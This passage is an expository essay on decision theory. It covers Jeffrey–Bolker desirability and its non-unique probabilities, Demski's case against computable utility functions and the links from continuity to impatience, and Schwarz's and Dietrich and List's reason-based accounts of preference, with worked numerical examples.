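V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

where

- ad − bc > 0,
- cV(T) + d = 1, so that the necessary proposition T still has probability 1, and
- cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, so that every probability is still positive.

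Dividing V′ by P′ gives the new desirability,

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. If c is zero, it is just a change of zero and unit, which is all that Savage's theory allows. To see that the ranking stays the same for other values of c, we can calculate

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / ((cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)).

All the other factors are positive, so U′(A) − U′(B) has the same sign as U(A) − U(B). According to Samet and Schmeidler, Kurt Gödel suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

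The formulas are simpler if T has a desirability of 0 on both scales. Then b = 0 and d = 1, so

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)).

If c is positive, good propositions become more probable and bad ones less probable, while differences in desirability shrink at the top of the scale and grow at the bottom.

Suppose the journal doesn't ask for revisions, so that Eve's paper will be either accepted or rejected. She gives each a probability of 1/2, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. Nothing else matters to her, so every more specific way for the paper to be accepted is also worth 1, and every more specific way for it to be rejected is worth −1. She also has a fair coin that has nothing to do with the journal. With a = 1 and c = 1/2, we get:

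| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Accepted, or rejected and heads | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Accepted or rejected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected, or accepted and heads | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Rejected | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Both scales put the five propositions, and all others in the algebra, in the same order. If r is the proportion of a proposition's probability P that comes from acceptance, its desirability is 2r − 1 on the first scale and 2(2r − 1) / (2r + 1) on the second, and both increase with r.

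Eve may therefore consider acceptance and rejection equally likely and think acceptance as good as rejection is bad. Or she may be 75% confident of acceptance and think rejection three times as bad as acceptance is good. The earlier formula for calculating probabilities from desirabilities doesn't help decide between these, because it gives acceptance a probability of 1/2 with the first set of desirabilities and 3/4 with the second.

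Her preferences are compatible with any probability of acceptance strictly between 0 and 1, because P′ of acceptance is (1 + c) / 2 and we can choose any c strictly between −1 and 1. For instance, she may be 99% confident of acceptance and think rejection 99 times as bad as acceptance is good.

But her preferences do fix some probabilities. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of equally good propositions by the same factor, so the ratio of those probabilities stays the same. Given that the paper is rejected, the probability of heads is 1/2 on every scale. The impartiality test works because it only compares equally good propositions. Propositions as good as T also keep their probabilities, because their factor is 1.

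With three outcomes, preferences determine more. Samet and Schmeidler's numerical example, applied to Eve, gives rejection, revision and acceptance a probability of 1/3 each and utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. The same preferences also fit probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. Revision keeps its probability of 1/3 because it is exactly as good as T. The probability of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3, and rejection has the rest.

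Samet and Schmeidler call the second set of probabilities more optimistic, because for any two outcomes it makes the better one relatively more likely. They call the second set of utilities more content, because a revision provides three quarters of the possible gain, so acceptance adds relatively little. They prove that all the pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit a given set of preferences lie along a line, and that greater optimism on this line always goes with greater contentment.

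### A limit or a defect

Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey explain this looseness by the preferences their theory leaves out. Suppose we could offer to have Eve's paper accepted if her coin lands heads and rejected if it lands tails. On the first scale, the gamble would be worth 0, and she would be indifferent between accepting the offer and leaving the decision to the journal. On the second scale, it would be worth ½ × 2/3 − ½ × 2 = −2/3, and she would turn it down. We could therefore learn from her response which of these scales was wrong.

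Jeffrey's theory doesn't include this gamble, because Eve knows her coin has no influence on the journal. It includes only the proposition "the coin lands heads and the paper is accepted, or it lands tails and the paper is rejected". On the second scale, the probability of acceptance given this proposition is still 3/4, so the proposition's desirability is 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 2 = 0, the same as on the first scale.

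A comment on the LessWrong post *Probability is real and value is complex* defends the looseness as realistic. The commenter points out that the theory only requires preferences that relate to the agent's current beliefs, not to arbitrary probabilities, and thinks that real preferences can, to some extent, be explained by either belief or value. The post represents each proposition by an arrow with horizontal component P and vertical component V, so desirability is the arrow's slope. Rotating all the arrows together keeps their slopes in the same order, provided that none passes the vertical.

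Whether we should accept this defence depends on what we think probabilities are. If they are states of mind, Eve can be 50% confident of acceptance even though her preferences among propositions don't reveal it, and the theorem shows a limit on what we can learn from those preferences. If probabilities only summarize preferences, she has a definite degree of belief that the coin will land heads but none that the paper will be accepted. That seems a serious defect, since people clearly can be more confident of one good outcome than of another.

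The looseness doesn't affect Eve's own choices, as long as she doesn't combine probabilities from one scale with desirabilities from another. It matters when we combine the preferences of several people. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility can be written as the sum of the individuals' utilities. When Broome tried to prove this in Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, the wider choice of utility functions made the proof harder, though he had expected it to help.

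One of his counterexamples has two people who agree that four possibilities are equally likely:

| Possibility | Value to the first person | Value to the second person | Value to society | Society's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3/8 |

If a proposition has a desirability of x for the first person and y for the second, its desirability for society is 2(x + y) / (4 + x − y). This increases with both x and y, so society shares any preference that both people have. But no choice of scales makes society's desirability the sum of the two people's.

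To rule out such cases, Broome assumes that everyone's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. He also assumes that for every rank in one person's ordering, there is a proposition with that rank about which everyone else is neutral. If nuclear war is near the bottom of someone's ranking, for example, there must be something that is just as bad for her but about which everyone else is neutral. Broome finds this implausible. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem may hold in other theories only because those theories require preferences between impossible gambles, and he thinks this is a reason to be cautious about the theorem.

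### Unbounded desirabilities and the St. Petersburg gamble

Assuming that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit would also solve the original problem. Every probability has to stay positive, so 1 + cU(A) must be greater than zero for every A. With U unbounded in both directions, this is possible only if c is zero. The preferences then fit just one probability measure, and we can change only the zero and unit of desirability.

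Broome gives an example of such preferences, using a number x chosen at random between 0 and 1. Suppose the goodness of the outcome is log x − log(1 − x), with natural logarithms. This falls without limit as x approaches 0 and rises without limit as x approaches 1, but its average is 0. The desirability of "x is above 0.5" is about 1.4, and that of "x is above 0.999" is about 7.9.

It isn't enough for desirabilities to be unlimited in one direction. Suppose the desirabilities are exactly the numbers strictly between −1 and 1. Setting c = −1 then gives the new desirability U / (1 − U), which increases without limit as U approaches 1. The preferences haven't changed, so the lack of an upper limit on one scale doesn't mean that anything is extremely desirable.

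Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey has explained what is special about preferences that are unbounded in both directions. Such preferences can't have a best or a worst proposition, but the same is true of some bounded preferences. Jeffrey gives an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque". This makes it hard to know how common unbounded preferences are, and nothing suggests that a rational agent must have them.

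Savage's theory doesn't allow unbounded utilities. Savage can assign any consequence to any event, so he could use them to construct the St. Petersburg gamble, the infinitely good coin-tossing gamble described earlier, with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on.

In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent gives them. Suppose A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are incompatible propositions with desirabilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If their probabilities are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, they contribute 3/2, 3/4, 3/8 and so on to the desirability of their disjunction, which is 3. We can't make that desirability infinite by changing the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because those aren't the agent's probabilities.

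If she did, the disjunction would be infinitely good, and combining it with something worse would leave it infinitely good, although the averaging condition requires the result to be worse. The theory therefore excludes such an agent. This restriction is weaker than Savage's, because it lets her desirabilities grow without limit as long as the probabilities shrink fast enough. However, it avoids the paradox by restricting what she can believe, given what she wants, so she can't believe someone who offers her a real St. Petersburg gamble with prizes that good.

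### Asking the agent for more

For agents with bounded desirabilities, we need more than their preferences to find their probabilities. We can also ask which propositions they consider more likely. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem of Bolker's kind that starts from comparisons of probability as well as preferences, both made under a supposition. He argues that the theorem can serve as a foundation for both evidential and causal decision theory.

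A little of this information goes a long way. Suppose Eve judges that A and B are equally likely, although they differ in desirability. If P already agrees with this judgment, then P′ agrees with it only if

1 + cU(A) = 1 + cU(B),

and so c must be zero. If she considers acceptance and rejection equally likely, that one judgment determines all her probabilities.

*Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* observes that theorems like Savage's also get unique probabilities from a ranking of events by confidence, but they derive this ranking from preferences. Joyce's approach does not derive the ranking this way. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to define belief in terms of preference, but not for someone who already thinks that beliefs and desires are separate states of mind.

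Samet and Schmeidler instead bring back Savage's acts. They assume that Eve ranks events given other acts as well as the journal she chose, and that these acts may lead to acceptance in different states. If two acts have the same consequences in two events, she must rank those events the same way under both acts. The impartiality test must also never give conflicting results about which of two events is more likely. Under these requirements, only one probability measure fits all her rankings. We can compare the probabilities of any two events by considering an act that makes them equally good. But the theorem requires Eve to have a ranking for every act under which each consequence is possible, which is close to what Savage required.

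Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, adds conditional sentences to the things an agent can prefer. Her preferences then determine a unique probability measure, and fix desirability except for its zero and unit. In his later unified theory, Bradley gives the prospect "g if f, and h if not f" the desirability

P(f)·U(f and g) + P(not f)·U(not f and h).

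The proposition "Accepted if the coin lands heads, and rejected if it lands tails" is therefore worth 0 on Eve's first scale and −2/3 on her second, the same values as the gamble. If she finds it worse than T, we can rule out the first scale.

This works only if the conditional means something different from "heads and accepted, or tails and rejected", which is worth 0 on both scales. The two are equivalent in ordinary Boolean logic. Bradley accepts Adams's Thesis, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, which states that a rational person's degree of belief in "if f, then g" is her probability of g given f. David Lewis and others have shown that this conflicts with the usual laws of probability if conditionals obey Boolean logic, so many philosophers have rejected the thesis. Bradley keeps it and gives up the Boolean logic of conditionals, because he thinks the thesis fits much of the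 evidence about how people reason with them.

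## Utility as a computable function of complete physical states

The view most opposed to Jeffrey and Bolker's starts from complete descriptions of the universe. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, named this view reductive utility and divided it into three tenets:

1. The worlds that a rational agent has beliefs about are the possible physical configurations of the universe.
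2. A utility function, which assigns a real number to each world, represents her preferences.
3. This function is computable.

Demski put the view together to oppose it. He had heard people defend it only in conversation, and he admitted that he might be attacking a straw man. In a later comment he called his contrast between reductive utility and Jeffrey's theory "a false dichotomy" for illustration. He had wanted to make three separate points, namely that we can define beliefs without worlds, that we can do the same for utilities, and that uncomputable utilities then seem less strange. One can therefore accept some of the tenets and reject others. Ramsey, for instance, assigned values to complete worlds but never required anyone to be able to compute those values.

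### The case for each tenet

The first tenet assumes that the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and that a list of statements about this stuff determines everything else. The statements must be logically independent, like Ramsey's atomic propositions. The best argument for the tenet is that a complete physical history leaves nothing to gamble on, which ends Broome's regress about the refreshing swim. If everything depends on the physical facts, two worlds that share all of them can't differ in how good they are. Demski allows for exceptions, such as the agent's location in the universe. The disadvantage is that preferences then depend on a physical theory that may be wrong.

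The second tenet allows people to care about things they will never observe. A mother who wants her children to be happy after her death wants more than to die believing that they will be. A function of worlds can represent her preference, unlike standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward that it receives. The tenet also implies that someone who knew every physical fact would have no uncertainty left, even about moral questions. The drawback is that the utility function has to identify whatever people care about from a physical description. If the world is a list of facts about quarks, the function has to determine from that list whether the mother's children are happy.

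The usual argument for the third tenet is that an agent must be able to use its utility function. If it chooses by searching for good worlds, it has to evaluate the worlds it finds. If the function is part of its brain, the brain has to compute it. Computability also seems natural to people who already assume that beliefs and physical laws are computable, and it seems harmless because it is hard to think of an ordinary preference that it excludes. Some of the preferences it does exclude lead to paradoxes, so a defender can count excluding them as an advantage.

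The argument from use is weaker than it looks, because no agent ever has a complete history of the universe to evaluate. An agent compares its options by their expected utilities, and whether it can compute those is a separate question. Computability also does little to guarantee usefulness, since it sets no limit on how long the computation may take.

### Why a computable utility is continuous

We can code a world as an infinite string of bits, ω, in which the *n*th bit is 1 if the *n*th statement on the list is true and 0 if it is false. Since the list covers all times, each string represents a complete history. A utility function U is computable if there is a program that takes any history ω and any rational number ε > 0, reads finitely many bits of ω, prints a number within ε of U(ω), and stops. There is no fixed limit on how many bits the program can read.

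It follows that U is continuous. That is, for every history ω and every ε > 0, there is a number *n* such that any history with the same first *n* bits as ω has a utility within ε of U(ω). Suppose we run the program on ω with precision ε/2. It prints a number *q* after reading only finitely many bits, all of them among the first *n* for some *n*. If we run it on another history ω′ with the same first *n* bits, it goes through the same steps and prints *q*. Since U(ω) and U(ω′) are both within ε/2 of *q*, they are within ε of each other.

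So far, *n* may depend on ω, but we can show that one number N works for all histories. We call a finite string unfinished if the program, running with precision ε/2, reads past its end. Suppose there were unfinished strings of every length. Then infinitely many of them would begin with 0, or infinitely many with 1. We choose a first bit that begins infinitely many unfinished strings, then a second bit such that infinitely many begin with those two, and so on. This gives an infinite history on which the program never stops, because it reads past every finite initial part of that history. But the program stops on every history, so there is a length N at which no string is unfinished, and the first N bits fix the utility of every history to within ε.

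U must also be bounded. When ε = 1, the program prints at most 2ᴺ different numbers, one for each possible beginning of length N, and every utility is within ½ of one of them. Computability therefore rules out the unlimited prizes of the St. Petersburg gamble.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) applies this result to agents that learn. It also shows that a program can calculate N for any given ε by trying longer and longer strings until none is unfinished.

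### Three examples

**Discounted reward.** Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the utility of a history is

*r*₀ + 0.9*r*₁ + 0.9²*r*₂ + 0.9³*r*₃ + …

After *n* steps, the remaining rewards can add at most 0.9ⁿ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This is about 0.0106 for *n* = 65 and about 0.0096 for *n* = 66, so the first 66 rewards determine the utility to within 0.01. Encoding them takes 66 bits if each reward is either 0 or 1, or 528 bits if we use eight bits for each reward.

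Demski's main example is an agent who gets 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. A history is now a string with a 1 for each day she presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that finds a 1 can stop and print 10. But if it reads only 0s, it can never stop. Suppose it stopped after *n* zeros and printed a number close to −10. It would print the same number for a history with *n* zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10. The utility jumps by 20 between histories that agree for as long as we like, so it isn't continuous and therefore isn't computable.

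The program fails only on the history in which she never presses the button. We can approximate the utility from below by starting with −10 and changing the estimate to 10 if we find a 1. While the estimate is −10, we don't know whether it is final.

**Long-run average reward.** Suppose the utility of a history is the limit of (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n* as *n* increases, or the lower limit if the average does not converge. This is much worse than the button, because we can learn nothing about the utility from any finite beginning of the history. Whatever the first million rewards are, the utility is 1 if all later rewards are 1, and 0 if all later rewards are 0. The function is therefore discontinuous at every history. An agent with this utility is indifferent to rewards lost over any finite period. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* uses the word "hyperopic" for consumers like this, who value only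 the long run.

### Continuity without computability

Every computable utility is continuous, but not every continuous utility is computable. To see this, we can use the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell us, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Let us number all programs, and let *h*ₙ be 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Now consider the utility function

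U(ω) = *h*₁ω₁/2 + *h*₂ω₂/4 + *h*₃ω₃/8 + …,

where ωₙ is the *n*th bit of ω. The bits after the first N contribute at most 1/2ᴺ, so the function is continuous, and seven bits fix it to within 0.01.

If this utility function were computable, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program *n* stops, we would take the history whose only 1 is in position *n*. Its utility is 1/2ⁿ if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't, so we could tell which by approximating it closely enough. For any fixed ε, a program can compute utilities to within ε by looking up the first few weights in a table, but no single program works for every ε.

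This preference is strange, but it separates two reasons for objecting to a utility function. The button preference is easy to describe but uncomputable because it depends on the whole infinite history. The weighted sum depends almost entirely on the first few bits, but nobody can work out all its weights.

### Continuity and impatience

Economists found the same restriction when studying preferences between infinite streams of consumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about the utility of such streams, including continuity, imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams.

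We can see why from streams of good and bad days, coded as 1s and 0s. Suppose that U is continuous and treats all days equally, so that exchanging two days never changes the utility. Then all streams with exactly one good day have the same utility. If the good day is day *n*, the stream agrees with the stream of only bad days on every day before *n*. By continuity, its utility must approach the utility of having no good days as *n* increases. Since its utility is the same for every *n*, a single good day must add no utility.

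A continuous utility that counts every additional good day as an improvement therefore can't treat all days equally. This kind of impossibility result comes from Diamond (1965), *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* describes a related conflict. If a continuous social welfare function counts every increase in wellbeing as an improvement, and its ranking of two streams doesn't change when we delay both by the same initial period, then the present is a dictator even among streams that converge, meaning roughly that the distant future can never overturn a preference.

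How much impatience continuity implies depends on which streams count as close. Two bit-string histories are close if they agree on a long initial segment. For consumption streams, the analogue is the product topology, in which streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial period. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, prove that this is the finest topology, within a standard class, for which every continuous preference is "eventually blind". If an eventually blind agent prefers one stream to another, there is a date after which no improvement to the worse stream, however large, changes her preference.

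For a computable utility on bit strings, this follows from the existence of N. If one history is better than another by 0.05 and the first N bits fix utilities to within 0.01, changing the later bits of the worse history cannot make it the better one.

*Myopic Economic Agents* (Brown and Lewis, 1981) studies a weaker property, myopia. A myopic agent stops caring about a fixed improvement if it is postponed for long enough, but she may still care about improvements that grow as they are postponed. For example, suppose an agent values each day's apples with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so that two apples a day are worth 2 and one apple a day is worth 1. Adding 2ᵏ⁺¹ apples a day to the worse stream after day *k* adds 2 to its value, however large *k* is, so she always prefers the improved stream. She is myopic but not eventually blind. The discounted reward in the first example was continuous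 in the product topology because the rewards had an upper limit, but her utility isn't.

Economists can avoid some of this impatience by measuring distance differently, for example by the largest difference on any single day, which Diamond also considered. An apple on day 1,000 is then as far from no apples as an apple on day 1. Andrade and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that continuity with infinitely many periods "reflects a value judgement". Someone who accepts the third tenet doesn't have this choice. If we measure the distance between bit strings by the largest difference in any position, all distinct histories are at distance 1 and every function is continuous, but a program can still read only finitely many bits.

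Economists made the assumption partly for convenience. It guarantees that optimal choices exist and, in the models that followed Truman Bewley, that prices behave well. Eveson and Thijssen complain that those models describe economies that "fizzle out", because they treat infinity as a time too distant to concern anyone.

### Continuity and the best policy

Research on artificial agents gives similar reasons for assuming continuity. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about its environment and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. Variants such as the one in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) replace reward with a utility between 0 and 1 for each finite history of actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025)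 generalizes AIXI to any continuous utility function of its history, which may be infinite. These histories record what the agent does and perceives, so the theory doesn't need the first tenet.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. In the simplest case, where each policy leads to one definite history, we can take a sequence of policies whose utilities approach the least upper bound. Infinitely many of them share a first action, infinitely many of those share a second action, and so on. These shared actions make up a policy, and by continuity its utility equals the least upper bound.

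Wyeth and Hutter show that without continuity there may be no best plan. In their example, an agent gets a reward only the first time she takes a certain action, and the reward at time *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at time 2 gives her 0.5 and acting at time 100 gives her 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step. If we try to construct the best plan as before, we get the plan of waiting forever, which gives her nothing. Some discontinuous utilities do have a best plan. For example, an agent with Demski's simple button preference can press the button on the first day and get the full 10.

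Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide what counts as a complete history, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time. One can interpret this as the agent's death, in which case finite histories need utilities too, or as ignorance about what happens next. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst possible continuation, which still earns the minimum reward of 1 at every remaining step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

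Their utilities have to be continuous but don't have to be computable. For some results on approximating the agent's expected utility, they also assume we can approximate the utility function from below. The sum with weights from the halting problem meets both conditions, since we can run all the programs for longer and longer and add each weight when its program halts. We can also approximate the button utility from below, but it isn't continuous.

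Yang and colleagues connect the same distinction to learning. They call an objective learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy in an unknown environment, within a limit that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and the numbers of states and actions. A limited number of observations is enough if the objective is continuous and the algorithm can look up its exact values. If the objective is computable, both the observations and the computation needed are limited. The proof replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first N steps, which existing algorithms can handle. This supports the third tenet more strongly than the argument from use does, though the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues had previously shown that objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express "the agent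 eventually presses the button", are not learnable in this sense over an infinite horizon.

### Whether the restriction is a loss

The computability restriction matters only if histories can be infinite. If every history ended within a known number of bits, a table could list all the utilities, and every utility function with rational values would be computable. Even with infinite histories, the average reward over the next N days is computable however large N is. For example, N could be a trillion, with all those days treated equally.

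A computable utility can't represent a preference about whether something ever happens. Suppose we replace the button preference with a continuous one, on which pressing the button for the first time on day *t* is worth −10 + 20 × 0.999ᵗ. Pressing it on day 0 is still worth 10, but pressing it on day 693 is worth about 0. A factor closer to 1 would slow the decline, but any continuous utility has to treat pressing the button late enough as almost the same as never pressing it. Similarly, someone with a continuous utility who wants humanity never to die out would have to regard sufficiently distant extinction as almost as good as survival.

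In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utilities. She distrusts generalization for its own sake and notes that researchers don't yet fully understand rational agents with computable utilities. This is a good reason to study the computable case first, but it doesn't show that other preferences are irrational. Someone who wants a promise kept eventually, however late, isn't obviously confused. Requiring that a best policy exist isn't convincing either, because an agent who always gains by waiting has a difficult problem even if her preferences are clear.

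### How much depends on the encoding

The proofs are about the list of statements, and time has no special role in them. If the universe is infinitely large, the list also has to cover infinitely many places, and a computable utility must give less and less weight to most of them. Reordering the list by a computable rule changes N, but it can't make an uncomputable utility computable.

The function becomes computable if we add "the agent presses the button on some day" to the start of the list, because a program can then read the first bit and print 10 or −10. But the new statement isn't logically independent of the others, so this violates the first tenet as Demski describes it. Some strings also now describe no possible world. For example, a 1 followed by 0s forever would mean that she presses the button on some day but not on any particular day. The proof that utilities are bounded required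 the program to stop on every string, so it no longer applies. The utility function "*n* if she first presses the button on day *n*, and 0 if she never does" is now computable on all the strings that describe worlds, although it has no upper limit.

A cleverer encoding can't avoid this problem. Suppose every string described a possible world, and we had one program to determine from the string whether she ever presses the button and another to determine whether she presses it on any given day. We could combine them into a program that prints 0 if she never presses it, and otherwise checks each day in turn and prints the first day on which she does. This program would stop on every string, so the numbers it prints would have an upper limit. There would therefore be a single day by which she has pressed the button in every world where she ever presses it.

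To make the button preference computable without such a deadline, we therefore have to either allow strings that describe no world or give up being able to read off what happens on each day. We could do the latter by using a single bit for whether she ever presses the button. But then the world wouldn't determine whether she presses it today, which is the kind of fact she can observe.

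## Basic desires and reasons as the source of desirability

The agent in Demski's button example cares about only one thing, so a single fact determines how good each infinite history is. Real people care about more than one thing, but probably not about every detail of the universe. If they want a limited number of things for their own sake, we may be able to derive the desirability of everything else from those wants and their beliefs.

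Jeffrey's rule doesn't by itself explain where desirabilities come from, because it only relates them to each other. If the picnic guest values Alder at 10 and Buckeye at 6, the rule determines how much she should value "Alder or Buckeye", but it doesn't explain why she likes Alder.

### Basic and derived desires

David Hume thought that beliefs and desires were independent, so two people could agree about all the facts and still want different things. Jeffrey's theory seems to conflict with this, since we can calculate an agent's probabilities from her desirabilities. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz resolves the conflict by distinguishing basic desires from derived ones. Someone might want a hammer because she wants to hang a picture and believes she needs a hammer to do it. This desire is derived, and would disappear if she changed her mind about how to hang pictures.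 Someone with a headache usually wants it to stop for its own sake, so this desire is basic. Schwarz thinks Hume was only talking about basic desires.

Schwarz imagines a person with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. Both are all-or-nothing, which gives four combinations:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 5 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | −5 |

Each combination settles everything she ultimately cares about, so she is indifferent between the more specific ways it could come true. Schwarz calls these combinations her concerns. "I am in pain" is not a concern, and its desirability depends on her beliefs. If she thinks she would have a 90% chance of being admired while in pain, its desirability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If she thinks the chance is 10%, its desirability is −4.4.

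We can find the desirability of any other proposition in the same way, by dividing it into concerns and applying Jeffrey's rule. The rule doesn't constrain the values of the concerns, because no concern is a disjunction of others. Any values for the concerns are therefore compatible with any probabilities, which fits Hume's view of belief and desire.

Concerns can also end Broome's regress about the refreshing swim before it reaches complete worlds. Making a concern more specific doesn't change its value, so the regress continues only if the agent always cares about some further detail. A government that wants to set aside people's beliefs, as in Broome's example, could ask them about their concerns if it knew what they ultimately cared about.

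### The umbrella

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, discusses a person who carries an umbrella because it is raining. Suppose she ultimately cares only about staying dry and having her hands free, with these invented values:

| | Hands free | Hands full |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 8 |
| Wet | 0 | −2 |

If she carries the umbrella, she will be dry with her hands full, which is worth 8 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 0.3, going without it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should take it. If the chance is 0.1, going without it is worth 9, so she should leave it at home. Her choice should switch at a chance of 0.2, where both options are worth 8, even though the values in the table stay the same.

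Her attitude to rain is also derived. If she is sure she will have the umbrella, rain and dry weather are both worth 8, so she doesn't care which it is. If she is sure she won't have it, rain is worth 0 and dry weather is worth 10.

### One weighing relation, many preferences

Decision analysts use a similar approach called multi-attribute utility theory. They represent each option by a list of attributes, such as the size, location and cost of a flat, and assume that a person's preferences between options depend only on how she ranks these lists. Schwarz regards Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory as a more flexible version of this approach, because it allows the relevant attributes to vary between situations.

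Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give the example of a person choosing between four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is only sweet, one is only healthy, and one is neither. They call a property motivationally salient if she focuses on it when she forms her preferences. Her ranking of the cakes depends on which properties are salient:

| Salient properties | Ranking, best first |
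|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Both; only healthy; only sweet; neither |
| Sweet | The two sweet cakes tie, then the other two tie |
| Healthy | The two healthy cakes tie, then the other two tie |
| None | All four tie |

All these rankings come from a single ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation. It puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then the empty combination. To compare two cakes, we list the salient properties of each and check which list ranks higher. More formally, if M is the set of salient properties and ≥ is the weighing relation, she finds x at least as good as y exactly when

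{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

Two axioms determine whether such a relation exists:

1. If two alternatives have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient, but neither of two alternatives has any of the new ones, her preference between those two alternatives stays the same.

Dietrich and List assume that if M and M′ are both possible sets of salient properties, so is the set of properties they share. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's rankings satisfy both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates all of them.

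The main step is to show that two combinations, A and B, compare the same way whichever alternatives we use to compare them. Suppose that x has exactly the salient properties in A and y exactly those in B when the salient set is M, and that the same is true of x′ and y′ when the salient set is M′. Everything in A and B belongs to both M and M′, so reducing M to the properties it shares with M′ removes nothing that x or y has. By the second axiom, the preference between x and y doesn't change. The same is true of x′ and y′ when we reduce M′ to the shared properties. With the salient set reduced to these shared properties, x and x′ have the same salient properties, and so do y and y′. By the first axiom, the agent is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′, so she must rank x and y the same way as x′ and y′.

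The weighing relation can be cyclic even if every ranking it generates is transitive. *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, also by Dietrich and List, gives the example of a buyer choosing among three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. She may rank "fast" above "big", "big" above "environmentally friendly", and "environmentally friendly" above "fast". She compares "fast" with "big" only when speed and size are salient and the environment is not. Each of the other two comparisons likewise requires that only its own two properties be salient, so no single ranking of the cars uses all three comparisons. If there were also cars with only one of these properties, she would have to rank them when all three properties were salient, and that ranking would use all three comparisons. Dietrich and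 List prove that if there is an alternative for every consistent combination of properties, there is a weighing relation that is complete and transitive.

Her choices can still be circular. Suppose that when she compares two cars, only the properties that distinguish them are salient. She then chooses the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle, so she could lose money by trading in a circle. Dietrich and List count it as an advantage of their theory that it can account for such choices, which standard theory can't, but explaining the choices doesn't make them reasonable.

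The theory also covers uncertain prospects. Suppose the agent always ranks prospects by expected utility, similar axioms hold, and there is an alternative for every consistent combination of properties. Then there is a function W that assigns a number to each combination. The utility of an alternative is the value of W for its salient properties, and the agent maximizes the expectation of that utility. Ordinary expected utility theory is the special case in which the salient properties never change.

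### Changing preferences without learning anything

We can apply this to the umbrella by using the table as W. When the chance of rain is 0.1 and both properties are salient, she leaves the umbrella at home because going without it is worth 9 and carrying it is worth 8. If "hands free" then stops being salient, being dry has a value of 8 and being wet −2, whether or not her hands are free. Carrying the umbrella is still worth 8, but going without it is now worth only 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7. She therefore takes it, although she thinks rain is no more likely than before.

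Dietrich and List apply the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose each player ranks outcomes by the sum of the payoffs that are salient to her. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better by not cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both payoffs are salient, the sums are 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she does better by cooperating. Her weighing relation and her knowledge of the game are the same in both cases.

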